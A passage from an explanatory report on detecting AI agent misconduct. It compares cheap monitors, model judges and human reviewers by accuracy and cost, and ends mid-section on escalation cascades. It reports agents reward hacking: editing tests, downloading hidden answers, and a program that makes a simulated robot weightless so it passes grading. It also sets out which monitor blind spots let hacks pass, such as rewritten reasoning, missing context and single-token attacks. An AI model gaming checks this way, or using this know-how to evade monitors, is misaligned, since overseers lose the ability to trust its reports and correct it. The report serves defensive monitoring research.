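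That advantage vanished without the agent's written reasoning. When Belenky and colleagues removed the reasoning from the test runs, the encoder caught 8.5% of hacks at a 5% false positive rate, compared with the 5% that guessing would catch. A new encoder trained only on commands and their output caught 23%. It detected hacks in which the agent searched for the program that checks the answers, but missed those that began with ordinary file browsing. Removing the reasoning hurt model judges less, with their detection rate falling from 62% to 44% in the benchmark's own tests.

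Another reason for caution about the 83% is that the hacking runs came from agents told to hack, and a language model then rewrote their messages to remove explicit mentions of hacking. Belenky and colleagues discarded the roughly one third of rewritten runs that still referred to the instruction. If the harmless runs kept their original wording, the encoder could still score well partly by recognising the rewriter's style. This would also help explain why it did so badly once the messages were removed.

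Another of their experiments suggests that style is not the whole explanation. In each of the 442 runs, they removed the one step that most affected the encoder's score. The encoder's detection rate fell from 91% to 64%, and the judge's fell from 71% to 60%, even though the steps were chosen only for their effect on the encoder. Removing a random step hardly changed the AUROC of either. The encoder and the judge therefore seem to rely on some of the same evidence, much of it from early in the run, when the agent inspects how its work will be checked.

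### A verdict in one forward pass

A larger model can also be cheap to run if it gives its verdict without reasoning first. Ferrao and Kumar call their monitors of this type Gleipnir, after the ribbon that binds a wolf in Norse myth. The score described earlier, the probability of "harmful" over "benign" as the next token, comes from two numbers that the model computes, z₁ for the token "1" (harmful) and z₀ for the token "0" (benign):

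s = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁).

If z₁ exceeds z₀ by 2, for instance, the score is 0.88. The answer format alone affects accuracy. Before any training, one 9-billion-parameter model had a mean pAUROC@20 of 0.698 when it answered this way and 0.486 when it had to give a whole number from 0 to 10.

To train the monitors, Ferrao and Kumar had a much larger model, Kimi K3, read 8,688 runs and recorded the probability p that it gave to "harmful" for each one. They discarded the runs where this teacher disagreed with the known label, which left 7,836, and trained the smaller models to minimise

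−p × log s − (1 − p) × log(1 − s).

This penalty is smallest when the monitor's score equals the teacher's probability, so the monitor learns which cases are borderline as well as which are bad. Training with this penalty raised the mean score of the 4-billion-parameter version to 0.79, from 0.72 with plain labels, but made almost no difference to the 27-billion-parameter version.

Ferrao and Kumar then tested the monitors on six benchmarks not used in training. The larger Gleipnir scored 0.951 and the strongest reasoning monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.942, a difference small enough to be chance. At a 1% false positive rate, Gleipnir caught 87% of the bad runs. The smaller version scored only 0.770. Size mattered more than training here, because the larger model had already scored 0.890 before any training from the teacher.

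The six benchmarks may overstate the accuracy of all these monitors. They exclude runs longer than 28,000 tokens (650 of the 1,500 runs in one benchmark), so they don't test the long inputs on which the Gemini probes did poorly. A developer with a million runs a day would also need a false positive rate far below 1%, and the benchmarks contain too few harmless runs to measure rates that low.

Gleipnir did much worse on two harder tests. One of them, SLEIGHT-Bench, contains 40 attacks that people designed to exploit the blind spots of strong monitors. Each attack is paired with a harmless run, and in several pairs the two runs differ by a single token. The larger Gleipnir had a pAUROC@20 of 0.299, within the range of other cheap monitors, while GPT-6.1 Terra reached 0.734. GPT-6.1 Terra also gave its verdict in a single token, so its lead must come from being a stronger model, not from reasoning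 at length. With only 40 attacks the scores are imprecise, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

The other test used runs in which 15 agent models worked on programming problems. The runs included 124 reward hacks. Ferrao and Kumar kept each monitor at the threshold where it had flagged 1% of harmless runs on the six benchmarks.

| Monitor | All 124 hacks flagged | 69 hacks on one unusual problem flagged | 55 other hacks flagged | Legitimate runs flagged |
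|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir, 4 billion parameters | 2% | 0% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Gleipnir, 27 billion parameters | 28% | 3% | 60% | 1.1% |
| Kimi K3, the teacher | 53% | 26% | 87% | 6.0% |

In the unusual problem, the tests accepted only one answer even though the task allowed several, and the agents added that answer to an otherwise correct program. Whether this is cheating depends on the agent's intent, and the monitors had access only to its actions. The larger Gleipnir caught 60% of the more typical hacks, which would be useful in a first check but misses far too many for it to be the only one. The teacher caught a larger share but raised more than five times as many false alarms, so part of its lead reflects a looser threshold.

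### Familiar and unfamiliar work

The cheap monitors that match strong ones were mostly trained on labelled runs similar to the test runs. Jiao and Anderson measured how much this similarity matters. They attached a linear probe to Qwen3-4B, a small language model that reads a finished run, and tested it on six agent-safety benchmarks. They trained the probe both with and without other runs from the benchmark it was tested on, and compared it with AgentDoG, a guard model trained to assess whole runs. Scores are in macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe runs, where 100 is perfect.

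| Benchmark | Probe trained on it | Probe trained only on the other five | AgentDoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 95.0 | 85.4 | 91.7 |
| TraceSafe | 77.5 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| ATBench | 93.5 | 59.8 | 61.3 |
| ASSEBench | 85.2 | 73.5 | 79.4 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 67.9 | 56.2 | 49.3 |
| AgentDojo | 65.1 | 58.8 | 41.5 |
| Average | 80.7 | 62.6 | 61.1 |

The probe scored 18 points lower on average when the benchmark was new to it, and did worse than AgentDoG on four of the six benchmarks. More elaborate versions of the probe kept a somewhat larger lead, averaging 65.7. A developer who saw only the first column would greatly overestimate how well the probe would do on a new kind of work.

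Advani's word-count detectors show a similar drop. Their AUROC was about 0.7 when they were trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, because the same fault appears in different words in each. They did much better on a new agent than on a new subject. When Advani left one model family out of training and tested on its runs, the average AUROC stayed above 0.89. It was lower across larger jumps between model generations, at 0.73 for detectors trained on runs from 2024 and tested on those of newer models.

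Monitors may be more likely to keep working through updates to a single model. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Qu (2026) built an activation monitor for an early version of a coding model and left the monitor unchanged while further training made the model hack more. The monitor still detected the hacking and could locate it within the model's output.

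A cheap monitor's training examples have to resemble new cases in the form of the evidence as well as the subject. Belenky and colleagues' encoder failed on runs from the same benchmark when the written reasoning was missing, and the plain-average Gemini probe failed on the same kind of request when the prompt was long. A stronger model can still have such problems, but it relies less on close matches in its training. This advantage matters most for rare or new kinds of misconduct, of which a developer may have no examples.

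For common faults, relatively few labelled examples can close the gap. With 50 to 100 examples each of false and real successes, Advani's simplest detector recovered to an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.83 in a new subject. In customer service, a database can supply those labels automatically. For faults that leave no record in a database, someone has to read runs closely enough to label them.

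## What does thorough review find, and where does it fail?

The reviewers in the earlier example recognised every bad run they opened, but real reviewers miss many. A thorough reviewer, whether a strong model, an investigating agent or a person, can improve on a quick verdict by reasoning longer about the record of a run, gathering evidence the record lacks, or comparing the run with others.

### Reasoning about the same record

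Longer reasoning does not reliably give a better verdict. Ferrao and Kumar's larger monitor matched a strong reasoning monitor without writing any reasoning, and Advani's model judges did worse than a detector that counts words. An experiment on Terminal-Wrench's hackable command-line tasks suggests that the contents of the record can matter more than the length of the reasoning.

In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) told agents to look for ways to pass each task's automatic tests without doing the work as intended. The agents produced 3,632 hacks on 331 tasks. GPT-5.4 then read three versions of each hack and rated how suspicious they looked. The researchers compared these ratings with its ratings of 2,352 honest runs by agents that had not received the instruction.

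| What the judge read | AUROC | Hacks caught at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole run, including the instruction to hack and the agent's reasoning | 0.97 | 82% |
| The run without the instruction, with the agent's messages rewritten to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Only the tool calls and their results | 0.92 | 44% |

The average score of the hacks fell only from 0.96 to 0.82, but more than half of the hacks in the last version fell below the threshold, which was set high because some honest runs also scored high. Rewriting the messages was most effective at hiding hacks that resemble legitimate work, such as a trivially simple method that happens to pass the tests.

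The 82% is weak evidence of careful reading, because the instruction to hack made the hacks easy to detect. Belenky and colleagues found that a classifier that only counted words in the first two steps of these unedited runs reached an AUROC of about 0.97, the same as the judge. The 44% is hard to interpret because the honest runs kept their commentary in all three comparisons, and the judge might have scored them differently without it. The middle row is probably closest to deployment, where nobody tells the agent to hack but the monitor can often read its reasoning.

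### Evidence from outside the run

Reviewers cannot recover a fact that the record leaves out, however well they reason. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which agents had to match billing records that belonged to the same customer. One agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public code repository and submitted them in the required format. It received full marks, as did an honest agent that worked from the records. A reviewer of the dishonest run can see the download, but has to know what the files contained to recognise the cheating.

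BenchShield collects evidence from the infrastructure that runs a benchmark, including what the agent could see or change, what the grading program read, and where the score came from. Model auditors then examine parts of this evidence. To test how much the extra evidence helped, the researchers also gave a model only the task, the run and its result. On a sample of 40 runs, that model was right 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. It missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. (These percentages fit a sample of 40 hacked and 40 honest runs better than 40 runs in total.) The full system was right in 96% of the cases where it reached a verdict.

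This comparison probably exaggerates the value of outside evidence. The full system gave no verdict in 18 of its 144 cases, and counting those as failures lowers its accuracy to 84%. Another 34 cases were the tasks' own reference solutions, which it cleared without error. The two tests also used different sets of runs. Missing facts alone would push a model's accuracy towards chance, not below it, so the model and the human annotators may have disagreed about what counts as a hack. BenchShield counts a forbidden attempt as a hack even if it never affects the score. The Terminal-Wrench judge did far better from the record alone, so 36% is not a general estimate of such judges' accuracy.

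The annotators' own labels show more clearly why outside evidence helps. They settled 456 runs by combining several sources:

| Evidence | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| The run | What the agent attempted |
| The grading program's code | Which attempts could have changed the score |
| The outcome record | Whether an attempt did change it |
| The task's configuration | Whether the environment offered the opportunity |

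Some agents tried to exploit a weakness that the grading program did not have. The annotators could not have known that these attempts failed if the score records and the grader's output had not survived.

Outside logs can also show nothing wrong when an agent has misbehaved. One agent had to write a program to calculate a simulated robot's movements. When the grader ran it, the program first made the robot almost weightless, so that nearly any movement would pass. The logs showed no forbidden actions because the agent had only written the file that the task required. A model auditor identified the cheating by reading the program and its edit history.

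A benchmark's operator controls the whole environment and can record anything in it. A developer whose agents work in customers' systems may not have access to the equivalent evidence, such as a customer's database or a colleague's emailed approval. A reviewer who cannot tell whether an action was authorised should be able to return "unknown", as BenchShield does, instead of guessing.

### Judging runs side by side

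Reviewers can also spot strange behavior by comparing a run with ordinary ones. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested this with TRACE, a set of 517 synthetic coding runs, 249 of them honest. Three software engineers had checked each run. Model judges read the runs one at a time or in groups of five or ten.

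The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read runs one at a time and 63% when it read them side by side. The study calls this score a "detection rate", but it is a macro-F1 score, not the share of hacks caught. A coin toss would score about 50%. Claude Opus 4.5 improved most, gaining 34 percentage points when it read runs in groups of ten. It flagged no honest runs when it read them one at a time, but it missed most of the hacks.

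Part of the gain may come from the wording of the task. The judge's published instructions are to look for outliers among several runs, which makes little sense when there is only one. The runs were also invented separately, so the judge was probably comparing different tasks. Comparing several attempts at the same task might be more useful, because an unusual step would stand out more.

Hacks also made up 10% to 75% of the runs in the mixed groups, far more than a developer is likely to see. If one run in 10,000 is bad, about 999 of every 1,000 groups of ten contain no bad run, and a judge that looks for an outlier in each group could raise many false alarms. The judges got better at naming the type of hack as the share of honest runs rose to 90%, but the study did not test shares near 99.99%.

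Comparison also did not fix some weaknesses. The judges were fairly good at identifying hacks that leave a mechanical trace, such as an edited test, but poor at identifying those that meet a requirement's wording while defeating its purpose. They sometimes cleared a run because the user had accepted the work, although the user had simply missed the problem.

A second model may not correct such mistakes, because the best judges probably make many of the same errors. The three best agreed on 91% of verdicts, about as often as a single model agreed with itself when asked again (90%). *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives an extreme case in which two graders approve everything and therefore agree 100% of the time.

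### What people add

People can supply knowledge that logs don't contain. For example, a manager may know that a customer was promised an unusual refund. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists users' context, preferences and expertise among the benefits of human oversight, along with the ability to adapt when requirements change. People can also have the authority to grant an exception or shut an agent down, and an organisation can hold them responsible for the decision.

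But someone can be responsible for work without understanding it well enough to judge it. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with a coding agent. Participants had to get the agent's code through automatic checks, and the researchers warned them that these covered only basic functionality. The code was correct in a third of the tasks, failed the checks in another third, and passed them despite a defect in the remaining third.

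Participants found and fixed these silent defects in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They did more than run the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the same agent to check its own code.

One defective function calculated a customer's balance but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the balance should then be zero. Participants had to think of such a test and interpret the result correctly. In 35 cases they produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

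Skill and feedback both seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though these groups had only seven and six people. Frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Professional reviewers with more at stake might do better than these participants, one of whom said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

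Many participants relied too much on the automatic checks. "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct," one said of the tests and the required checks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found that some developers who use software agents also treat test results as a guarantee that code is correct. A low score from an automated monitor could reassure a reviewer in the same way. If so, the reviewer would be most likely to overlook the bad runs that the monitor had missed. Developers could reduce this risk by hiding the score until the reviewer has reached a verdict.

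### When bad runs are rare

In that experiment, one task in three contained a silent defect. Reviewers of deployed agents may go days without seeing a bad run, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured this low-prevalence effect in 2005. Their searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

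Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

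Some kinds of target can be rare even when targets in general are not. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied millions of searches in a game where players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a reviewer who sees many faked test results might become good at spotting them but still miss a data theft if only one occurs that year.

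Random audits can uncover kinds of misbehaviour no monitor was designed to find, but this main advantage is weaker when reviewers miss bad runs. If one run in 10,000 is bad and reviewers recognise every bad run they see, a 95% chance of finding at least one requires about 30,000 reviews. That rises to about 43,000 if reviewers miss 30% of bad runs, and to about 111,000 if they miss 73%. At 500 reviews a day, 30,000 reviews take two months and 111,000 take more than seven.

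A good ranking shows reviewers more bad runs and might therefore also make them more likely to recognise each one. If reviewers open the 500 runs that monitor A from the earlier example scored highest, 8% of what they read is bad, compared with 0.01% in a random audit. Reading a run is different from searching an image, though, so the effect on recognition could be much larger or smaller.

Telling reviewers to be more careful is unlikely to be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes several failed remedies, including making searchers wait before they answer and showing them which parts of an image they had not looked at. Planting known targets among the real cases helped, mainly when the planted targets resembled the real targets.

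A model judge that reads each run separately has no memory of the thousands of clean runs before it, so it should not lose vigilance in this way. It can still make the same mistake on every run of the same kind, whereas people's mistakes vary more.

### Using a review as the reference

Researchers often measure a lightweight monitor against the verdicts of a thorough review. Errors in the review can make the measured detection rate too high or too low.

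Suppose a set of runs includes 100 bad ones. Reviewers recognise 70 of them and never mark a harmless run as bad. A cheap monitor catches 80 of the 100, so its true detection rate is 80%. Its measured rate depends on which 80 it catches, because the evaluation counts only the 70 bad runs that the reviewers recognised.

| Bad runs that the monitor catches | Caught among the reviewers' 70 | Measured detection rate |
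|---|---|---|
| 80% of those the reviewers recognised and 80% of those they missed | 56 | 80% |
| All 70 that the reviewers recognised and 10 that they missed | 70 | 100% |
| 50 that the reviewers recognised and all 30 that they missed | 50 | 71% |

The monitor in the last row would add the most to the reviewers' work because it finds everything they miss. But it gets the lowest score, and the evaluation counts its 30 best flags as false alarms. The monitor in the middle row gets a perfect score because it shares most of the reviewers' blind spots. Shared blind spots are a particular risk when a monitor is trained on the reviewers' labels or relies on the same evidence, such as the agent's written reasoning.

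Harmless runs that reviewers wrongly label bad can distort the result even more when bad runs are rare. Suppose the 100 bad runs are among 100,000, and the reviewers also label one in every 1,000 harmless runs bad. Their bad labels now cover about 100 harmless runs along with the 70 bad ones they caught. If a monitor has an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are unrelated to the reviewers', it flags 56 of the 70 and one of the 100. Its measured detection rate is 34%, mostly because it correctly didn't flag harmless runs that the reviewers had labeled bad.

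Some of the results above have this problem. Bercovich and colleagues used a language model to classify the Terminal-Wrench runs and checked only some of them by hand. The detection rates of the GPT-5.4 judge and of Belenky and colleagues' encoder therefore partly measure agreement with another model. TRACE has more human checking, but Deshpande and colleagues dropped the roughly 19% of generated runs that the engineers rejected. The engineers rejected runs more often in subjective categories. Dropping the rejected runs makes the remaining labels more reliable but the benchmark less representative of the ambiguous cases reviewers face.

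Advani's labels are better in this respect because a database recorded whether each task had succeeded, but few kinds of misconduct leave such a clear record. Where reviewers' verdicts are the only labels, cases where the monitor disagrees with them are worth rechecking with more evidence, since some will be the reviewers' mistakes. But this rechecking cannot find bad runs that both the monitor and the reviewers passed.

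## What does each approach cost?

Suppose a developer's agents complete 100,000 runs a day, each about 12,430 tokens long, the average in Ferrao and Kumar's timing test. A monitor that reads every run once processes about 1.24 billion tokens a day. On a GPU rented by the hour, the smaller of Ferrao and Kumar's one-pass monitors costs $0.0108 per million tokens and the larger one $0.0437, or about $13 and $54 a day.

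| Who reads every run | Price per run | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass monitor, 4 billion parameters | $0.00013 | $13 |
| One-pass monitor, 27 billion parameters | $0.00054 | $54 |
| Model judge (assumed price) | $0.01 | $1,000 |
| Person (assumed price) | $10 | $1,000,000 |

The model judge's price matches a rough estimate by Belenky and colleagues for one GPT-5.4 call on about 10,000 tokens. A person costs $10, based on ten minutes of work at $60 an hour.

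The assumed judge price and human review time may both be too low. Ferrao and Kumar list prices of $3.39 to $94.79 per 1,000 runs for general-purpose models that write a rationale, and those runs were shorter than the ones in this example. The most expensive of these judges would cost more than $9,000 a day. A person would need more than half an hour to read 12,430 tokens of ordinary prose, so ten minutes allows only a skim. Even at that pace, the developer would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight hours a day.

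The prices of the one-pass monitors assume that the GPU is never idle. The larger monitor would process the day's runs in under seven hours and the smaller one in under two, but renting the GPU for 24 hours costs $192 either way. A developer with little traffic therefore pays more per run, unless it shares the hardware.

### From the price of reading to the full cost

Every run gets the cheap check, which costs c. If the developer sends a share e of all runs to a model reviewer that costs m per review, that adds e × m per run. If it sends a share q to people whose time costs h per review, that adds q × h.

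Monitoring also disturbs harmless work. If it interrupts a share g of harmless runs and each interruption costs w, the expected cost per run is (1 − b) × g × w, where b is the base rate. Finally, some bad runs get through. If the whole system catches a share D of them in time, and catching one prevents harm worth V on average, the expected loss is b × (1 − D) × V. Altogether,

cost per run = c + e × m + q × h + (1 − b) × g × w + b × (1 − D) × V.

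A monitor's mistakes can cost far more than running it. Suppose the larger one-pass monitor, which costs $54 a day, has the rates from the earlier example, an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. One run in 10,000 is bad, or ten a day, and the developer pauses every flagged run without further review. If each mistaken pause wastes $5 of somebody's time and each missed bad run does $2,000 of damage, the 1,000 mistaken pauses cost $5,000 a day and the two missed runs cost $4,000. Including the $54 for the monitor, the total is $9,054 a day.

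Reading the runs accounts for less than 1% of that total, so a monitor with a lower price per token can still cost more overall. For example, a model judge that cost $1,000 a day and caught the same eight bad runs would be cheaper overall if it paused fewer than about 810 harmless runs instead of 1,000.

V is the hardest number to estimate. If one bad run in 1,000 causes $10 million of damage and the others cause $100 each, the average is about $10,100, and nearly all of it comes from an event that the developer may never have seen. Some of the damage may also fall on others, as it did on Hugging Face in July 2026, so a developer that counts only its own losses will buy too little monitoring.

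### When a review is worth its price

Let p be the probability that a particular run is bad, given everything known before the review. The review costs k, and the reviewer recognises a bad run with probability r. Without a review, the expected loss is p × V. With one, it is k + p × (1 − r) × V. The review is worthwhile when the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to

p × r × V > k.

A run is worth escalating when the harm its review is expected to prevent exceeds the review's cost, k. If the review might interrupt harmless work, k should also include the expected cost of the interruption.

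The cost of finding one bad run is k / (p × r). The next table uses the same cheap monitor and assumes that reviewers recognise every bad run.

| Which runs get a review | Bad runs among them | Cost per bad run found, model judge at $0.01 | Cost per bad run found, person at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged runs | 1 in 126 | $1.26 | $1,260 |
| Runs picked at random | 1 in 10,000 | $100 | $100,000 |
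| Unflagged runs | 1 in 49,500 | $495 | $495,000 |

If a bad run does $2,000 of damage, human review is worth paying for only on flagged runs, while the model judge is worth paying for on every run, including those the cheap monitor passed. But if reviewers miss 30% of bad runs, every figure in the table rises by 43%, and a judge with many false alarms could cost more in interruptions than it saves.

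A monitor's score has to be adjusted for how common bad runs are before it can be used as p. Half of the runs in Ferrao and Kumar's training data were harmful, so a score of 0.88 corresponds to odds of about 7.4 to 1 when half of all runs are bad. If only one run in 10,000 is bad, the same evidence gives odds of 7.4 to 9,999, or a probability of about 1 in 1,350. A $10 review of such a run is then worthwhile only if catching a bad run prevents more than about $13,500 of harm.

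If reviewers don't have time for every run that passes the test, they should start with the runs that have the largest values of p × r × V, which may not have the highest scores. With equally reliable reviewers, a run with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 million of damage (an expected $1,000) should come before one with a 50% chance of causing $100 (an expected $50).

The rule undervalues random audits because it counts only the harm in the run under review. In this example, finding one bad run at random costs $100,000 of people's time. But if all ten bad runs a day have the same cause, and finding one lets the developer fix it, the fix prevents $20,000 of damage a day, which covers the cost of the audit in five days.

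### Delay and mistaken blocks

A blocking monitor has to check actions as they come, and each check covers the run up to that point. If a run has n steps of equal length, the checks together read

1/n + 2/n + … + 1 = (n + 1) / 2

times the length of the run. For 20 steps, that is 10.5 times. Ferrao and Kumar's test runs needed about 20 checks each, and the monitor had to process 12.1 times as many tokens as it would for a single reading of each finished run.

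Much of this is repetition, which a server can avoid through prefix caching: keeping its earlier computations and processing only the new text. For 100,000 runs a day, checking every action with the larger monitor costs about $661 without caching and $179 with it, while reading each finished run once costs $54.

With caching, the checks delay each run by about 0.8 seconds in total. A model of the same size that writes a rationale takes about five seconds per verdict, so 20 checks would add roughly a minute and a half. That hardly matters for an agent working overnight, but it could irritate someone waiting for each answer. Delay is one reason Anthropic's auto mode lets its coding agent edit files within a project without a check. Users can inspect and reverse such edits later through version control.

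Mistaken blocks can cost far more than computation. With 20 checks per run, the developer's agents go through two million checks a day. At the 0.4% error rate that Anthropic measured on harmless actions, about 8,000 of these would wrongly block the agent. If the agent then tries another way, as it normally does in auto mode, and each retry costs a cent, the blocks cost $80 a day. If each block interrupts a person for five minutes, they cost $40,000 a day.

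Approving each action takes so much effort that many people avoid it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, write that users of OpenAI's Codex used to have to choose between frequent approval requests and a mode with full access and little oversight. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Users approved 97% of the requests they did see.

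Human reviewers cost more than automated ones but caught fewer dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were approving routine requests rather than spending ten minutes on each, so the result is weak evidence about careful human review. But it shows that a developer can pay for people's time without getting much depth.

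Who pays also affects whether a monitor stays on. Anthropic stopped charging individual and team subscribers for the classifier's tokens in August 2026, which removed one reason to switch it off.

### Recovering the set-up cost

A trained monitor costs money before it catches anything, because someone has to collect and label runs. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, give a formula for how long a monitor takes to repay this. Their probes read an agent's activations during its first few steps and stop runs that seem likely to fail, which saves the computation that the rest of the run would have used. The number of runs needed to break even is

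N = C_data / (s × C̄ − C_mon).

C_data is the one-time cost of collecting runs, extracting activations and training the probes. C̄ is the average cost of a run without the monitor, s is the share of that cost the monitor saves, and C_mon is the cost of monitoring one run. If the average saving per run, s × C̄, is no larger than C_mon, the monitor never recovers C_data.

Suppose setting up the probes costs as much as 1,000 ordinary runs, and monitoring adds 1% to the cost of each run. In Ruan and colleagues' best case, the probes saved 60% of the tokens the agents generated, so they would break even after about 1,700 runs. In a harder environment, with a weaker model and a stricter limit on mistaken stops, the probes saved only 2.4%, so they would need about 71,000 runs to break even. If monitoring added 3% instead of 1%, they never would. Ruan and colleagues did not measure what their probes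 cost to run in practice.

The formula also leaves out the cost of stopping runs that would have succeeded. The policy behind the 60% saving aimed to let 90% of those runs continue, so it lost about one success in ten. If half of all runs would succeed, the policy loses money once a success is worth more than about 12 times the cost of a run, unless the developer can cheaply try again.

The same reasoning applies to a monitor that looks for misconduct, except that the benefit is prevented harm instead of saved computation. In the example above, the larger monitor prevents an average of 16 cents of damage per run (0.0001 × 0.8 × $2,000). Mistaken pauses cost 5 cents per run and reading the run costs about a twentieth of a cent, so the net benefit is about 11 cents.

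Labelling examples of bad runs could easily be the largest set-up cost. If people read runs at random, finding 50 bad ones would take about 500,000 reviews and cost $5 million, which the monitor would take about 15 months to repay. If reviewers used complaints from users to choose which runs to read, and one in 100 of those runs was bad, the same 50 examples would cost $50,000 and the monitor would repay that in five days. This difference helps explain why researchers so often train monitors on runs in which they told an agent to misbehave.

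This cost can recur. Ruan and colleagues advise refitting the probes and their thresholds on newly labelled data when the agent's work changes, so a monitor that takes 15 months to break even may be out of date before then.

### Paying for depth everywhere

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model, to review 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The model had access to everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning, and OpenAI sent the more severe cases to people within 30 minutes. Most of the unmonitored traffic came from unusual or local set-ups.

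This approach lets a strong reader see the bad runs that a cheap first check would miss. The escalation rule also supports it when a judge costs about a cent and bad runs do thousands of dollars of damage. It suits internal coding agents particularly well because they may have access to the developer's code and research systems, and the developer does not have to pay list prices for its own models.

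A judge can also cost much less to run than the agent it monitors, even when both use the same model, because a model reads faster than it writes. In Ferrao and Kumar's tests, a 27-billion-parameter model on one GPU read a whole run in about half a second, then took another five seconds to write a rationale of about 460 tokens. Serving many requests at once narrows the gap between reading and writing speed, but an agent may write thousands of tokens over many steps, while its judge can read the result once and write a paragraph.

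OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much inference compute as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. The estimate is for OpenAI's newer layered system, not for having the strongest model read everything.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* equates the overhead with a fifth of a computing cluster. The share is somewhat smaller, because 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of work is a sixth of the total, and only if the whole cluster does monitored work. That is still a great deal of hardware. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company would not pass the cost directly to customers.

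A judge that costs one cent per run doubles the cost of a one-cent run, adds 20% to a five-cent run, and adds 0.2% to a $5 run. Whether that overhead is reasonable depends on what the runs are worth. A developer might accept it for agents that can change production systems but not for agents that sort email.

Reviewing nearly all of one kind of work can also leave another kind unreviewed. OpenAI's 99.9% coverage did not include the evaluations that led to the July intrusion. Even a modest check of those evaluations would probably have been a better use of money than reviewing coding runs more thoroughly.

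### Will falling prices remove the trade-off?

Prices have fallen quickly enough to make this a serious possibility. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that the price of tokens fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, halving every 1.10 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*.

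If the price of a judge model that costs one cent per run halves every 1.10 years, it will fall to about 0.15 cents in three years, and reading 100,000 runs a day will cost $151 instead of $1,000. A developer could then read every run with a model that is too expensive to use that widely today.

But cheaper tokens also make it cheaper to run more agents. If the number of runs doubles every year, the developer will have 800,000 a day after three years, and the judge's bill will be about $1,200, slightly more than it is now. A 20% compute overhead may stay at 20%, because agents and their monitors use the same kind of computation and would get cheaper together.

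The judge may also have to improve as the agents do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) confirms that the price of a fixed level of performance falls rapidly, but it also finds that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models. A cheap judge with last year's abilities may be good enough for ordinary faults, but is less likely to be so for a new agent whose work it cannot follow.

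Human review does not become cheaper in the same way. Suppose the developer spends $1,000 a day to have a model judge read all 100,000 runs and $10,000 a day to have people review the 1% it sends them. If the judge's price falls by 90%, the daily total falls from $11,000 to $10,100, a saving of only 8%. If traffic then grows eightfold and people still review 1% of runs, their time costs $80,000 a day.

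Developers already describe people as the limiting factor. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) says that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can oversee thoroughly. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) says that approving every command becomes a bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

Falling prices make it easier to replace shallow model checks with deeper ones, and on many valuable tasks a developer can already afford a capable model judge for every run. Lower prices help much less with decisions that still need a person. If traffic grows eightfold and human reviews stay at 1,000 a day, the share of runs that people see falls from 1% to 0.125%. Cheaper judges make that drop safe only if they are accurate enough to settle the other cases themselves.

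## How do escalation schemes combine the two?

A judge that costs a cent per run is affordable at 100,000 runs a day but expensive at ten million, so developers often use a lighter monitor to select which runs the judge reads. This can cut the cost by a factor of ten and produce far fewer false alarms than having the judge read every run.

### The two-threshold rule

Kramár and colleagues state the usual rule in their work on Gemini. A monitor that uses little compute gives each input a score s, and the developer sets a lower threshold τ₁ and an upper threshold τ₂.

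| Score | What the cascade does |
|---|---|
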